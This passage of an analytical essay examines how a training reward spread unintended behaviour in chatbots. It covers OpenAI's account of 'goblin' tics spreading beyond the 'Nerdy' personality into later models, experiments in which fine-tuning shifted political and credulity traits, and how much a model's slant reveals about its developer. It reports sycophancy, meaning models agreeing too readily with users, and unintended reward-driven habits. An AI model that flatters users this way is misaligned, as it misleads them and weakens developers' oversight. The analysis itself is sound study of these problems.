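OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often, and "gremlin" 52% more often, after the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The words appeared in metaphors and became more common with GPT-5.4.

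OpenAI traced them to "Nerdy", an optional personality for ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for playful language, and a reward signal encouraged that style during training. The signal also happened to favour goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it tended to give answers containing these words higher scores than other answers to the same problem. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins, so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent as elsewhere:

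(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

The other third of the goblin mentions matters more for control, because those mentions appeared without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI had applied the reward only when that prompt was present, yet during training, mentions without it rose by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI thinks the habit then reinforced itself, because some outputs that mentioned goblins became fine-tuning data and the next round of training made goblins even more likely.

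OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never offered that personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Like xAI, OpenAI used a prompt to suppress a behavior it had not removed from the model.

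A reward meant for one setting changed a commercial model's behaviour in others and affected later versions. This weakens the objection that trained behaviour spreads only when the dataset is tiny. The evidence is limited, though, because what spread was a favourite word, which is much simpler than an opinion about taxes.

A political habit, such as criticising government regulation, could spread in the same way without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a company offers a "plain-speaking" personality, and the reward for it happens to favour answers that sneer at bureaucrats. Users who never chose that personality might start to see such remarks, and the next model might learn them from the old one's answers.

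### Whether politics is special

A small change seems able to spread even when it doesn't involve politics. Graham's team also trained GPT-4.1 on 100 accurate answers about food safety, written in the voice of a wellness magazine. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher scores meant more credulous, wellness-style answers, the model moved by 0.49 on health and 0.42 on the weather. Its score for resisting users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Its answers to neutral control questions also moved by 0.27, so part of the change was probably just the writing style.

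Political opinions also tend to come in groups, but other traits can too. OpenAI found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics along with the goblins.

Politics is different mainly because people find it harder to agree on what counts as an error. OpenAI could count goblins, and hardly anyone would have defended having so many in a programming tool. Sycophancy is harder to measure, but most people can agree that a chatbot should not praise a dangerous decision. A developer correcting a political slant has to choose a neutral point first. If it moves the answers on immigration to the right, some people will think it has not gone far enough and others that it has gone too far, and better testing cannot settle that disagreement.

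Sycophancy can also be a political problem, because a chatbot that agrees too readily will support left-wing claims from one user and right-wing claims from another. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. This is consistent with the small effect of memory in the Princeton study.

### What a slant reveals about the developer's intentions

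Many people assume that a model's political slant is what its developer wanted, though few would assume that OpenAI wanted the goblins. DiResta argues that a model's outputs reflect its creators' values, incentives and editorial judgements as well as its training data. She saw Grok's repeated comments about South Africa as the imposition of "a clear political bias and editorial stance". That was reasonable, because xAI confirmed that someone had told Grok to give a specific response, but the same inference is much riskier when nobody knows what produced the slant.

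Grok's politics were often the opposite of what xAI wanted, so they were a poor guide to the company's intentions. The Decoder mentions research that placed Grok 2 to the left of ChatGPT, and *Grok Grok* describes Grok 3 as "rather woke" and extremely hostile to Musk and Trump.

Bayes' rule can show how much a slant should change someone's opinion of the developer:

odds of intention after seeing the slant = odds before × P(slant | intended) ÷ P(slant | not intended)

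Rozado found a left lean in nearly every chatbot he tested in early 2024, so one was almost as likely to appear when developers didn't intend it as when they did. Seeing a left lean should therefore hardly change the odds that developers intended it. A strong right lean is better evidence of intention because it rarely appears by default, but it is not proof. Balanced answers about economics moved GPT-4.1 to the right, and Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions although its system prompt did not mention him.

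A developer's actions are usually better evidence of its intent than the model's output. An instruction to ignore sources critical of two named men has a fairly clear purpose, as does a change to an answer soon after the owner complains about it. But an instruction shows only what the person who wrote it wanted, and xAI said that the person who wrote the one about sources had acted alone.

DiResta wants companies to publish each version of their system prompts, keep audit trails of outputs, and disclose when they adjust a model in response to the news, a regulator or an executive. Disclosing changes to training would probably help most, because users have often extracted system prompts but have no comparable way to find out what a company rewarded during training.

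A developer can also be responsible for a slant it never intended if it learns that its model favours one party and chooses to release the model anyway. OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-5.5. It did not plan the goblins, but its employees noticed them during testing, and the company decided that an instruction in the prompt was good enough for Codex.
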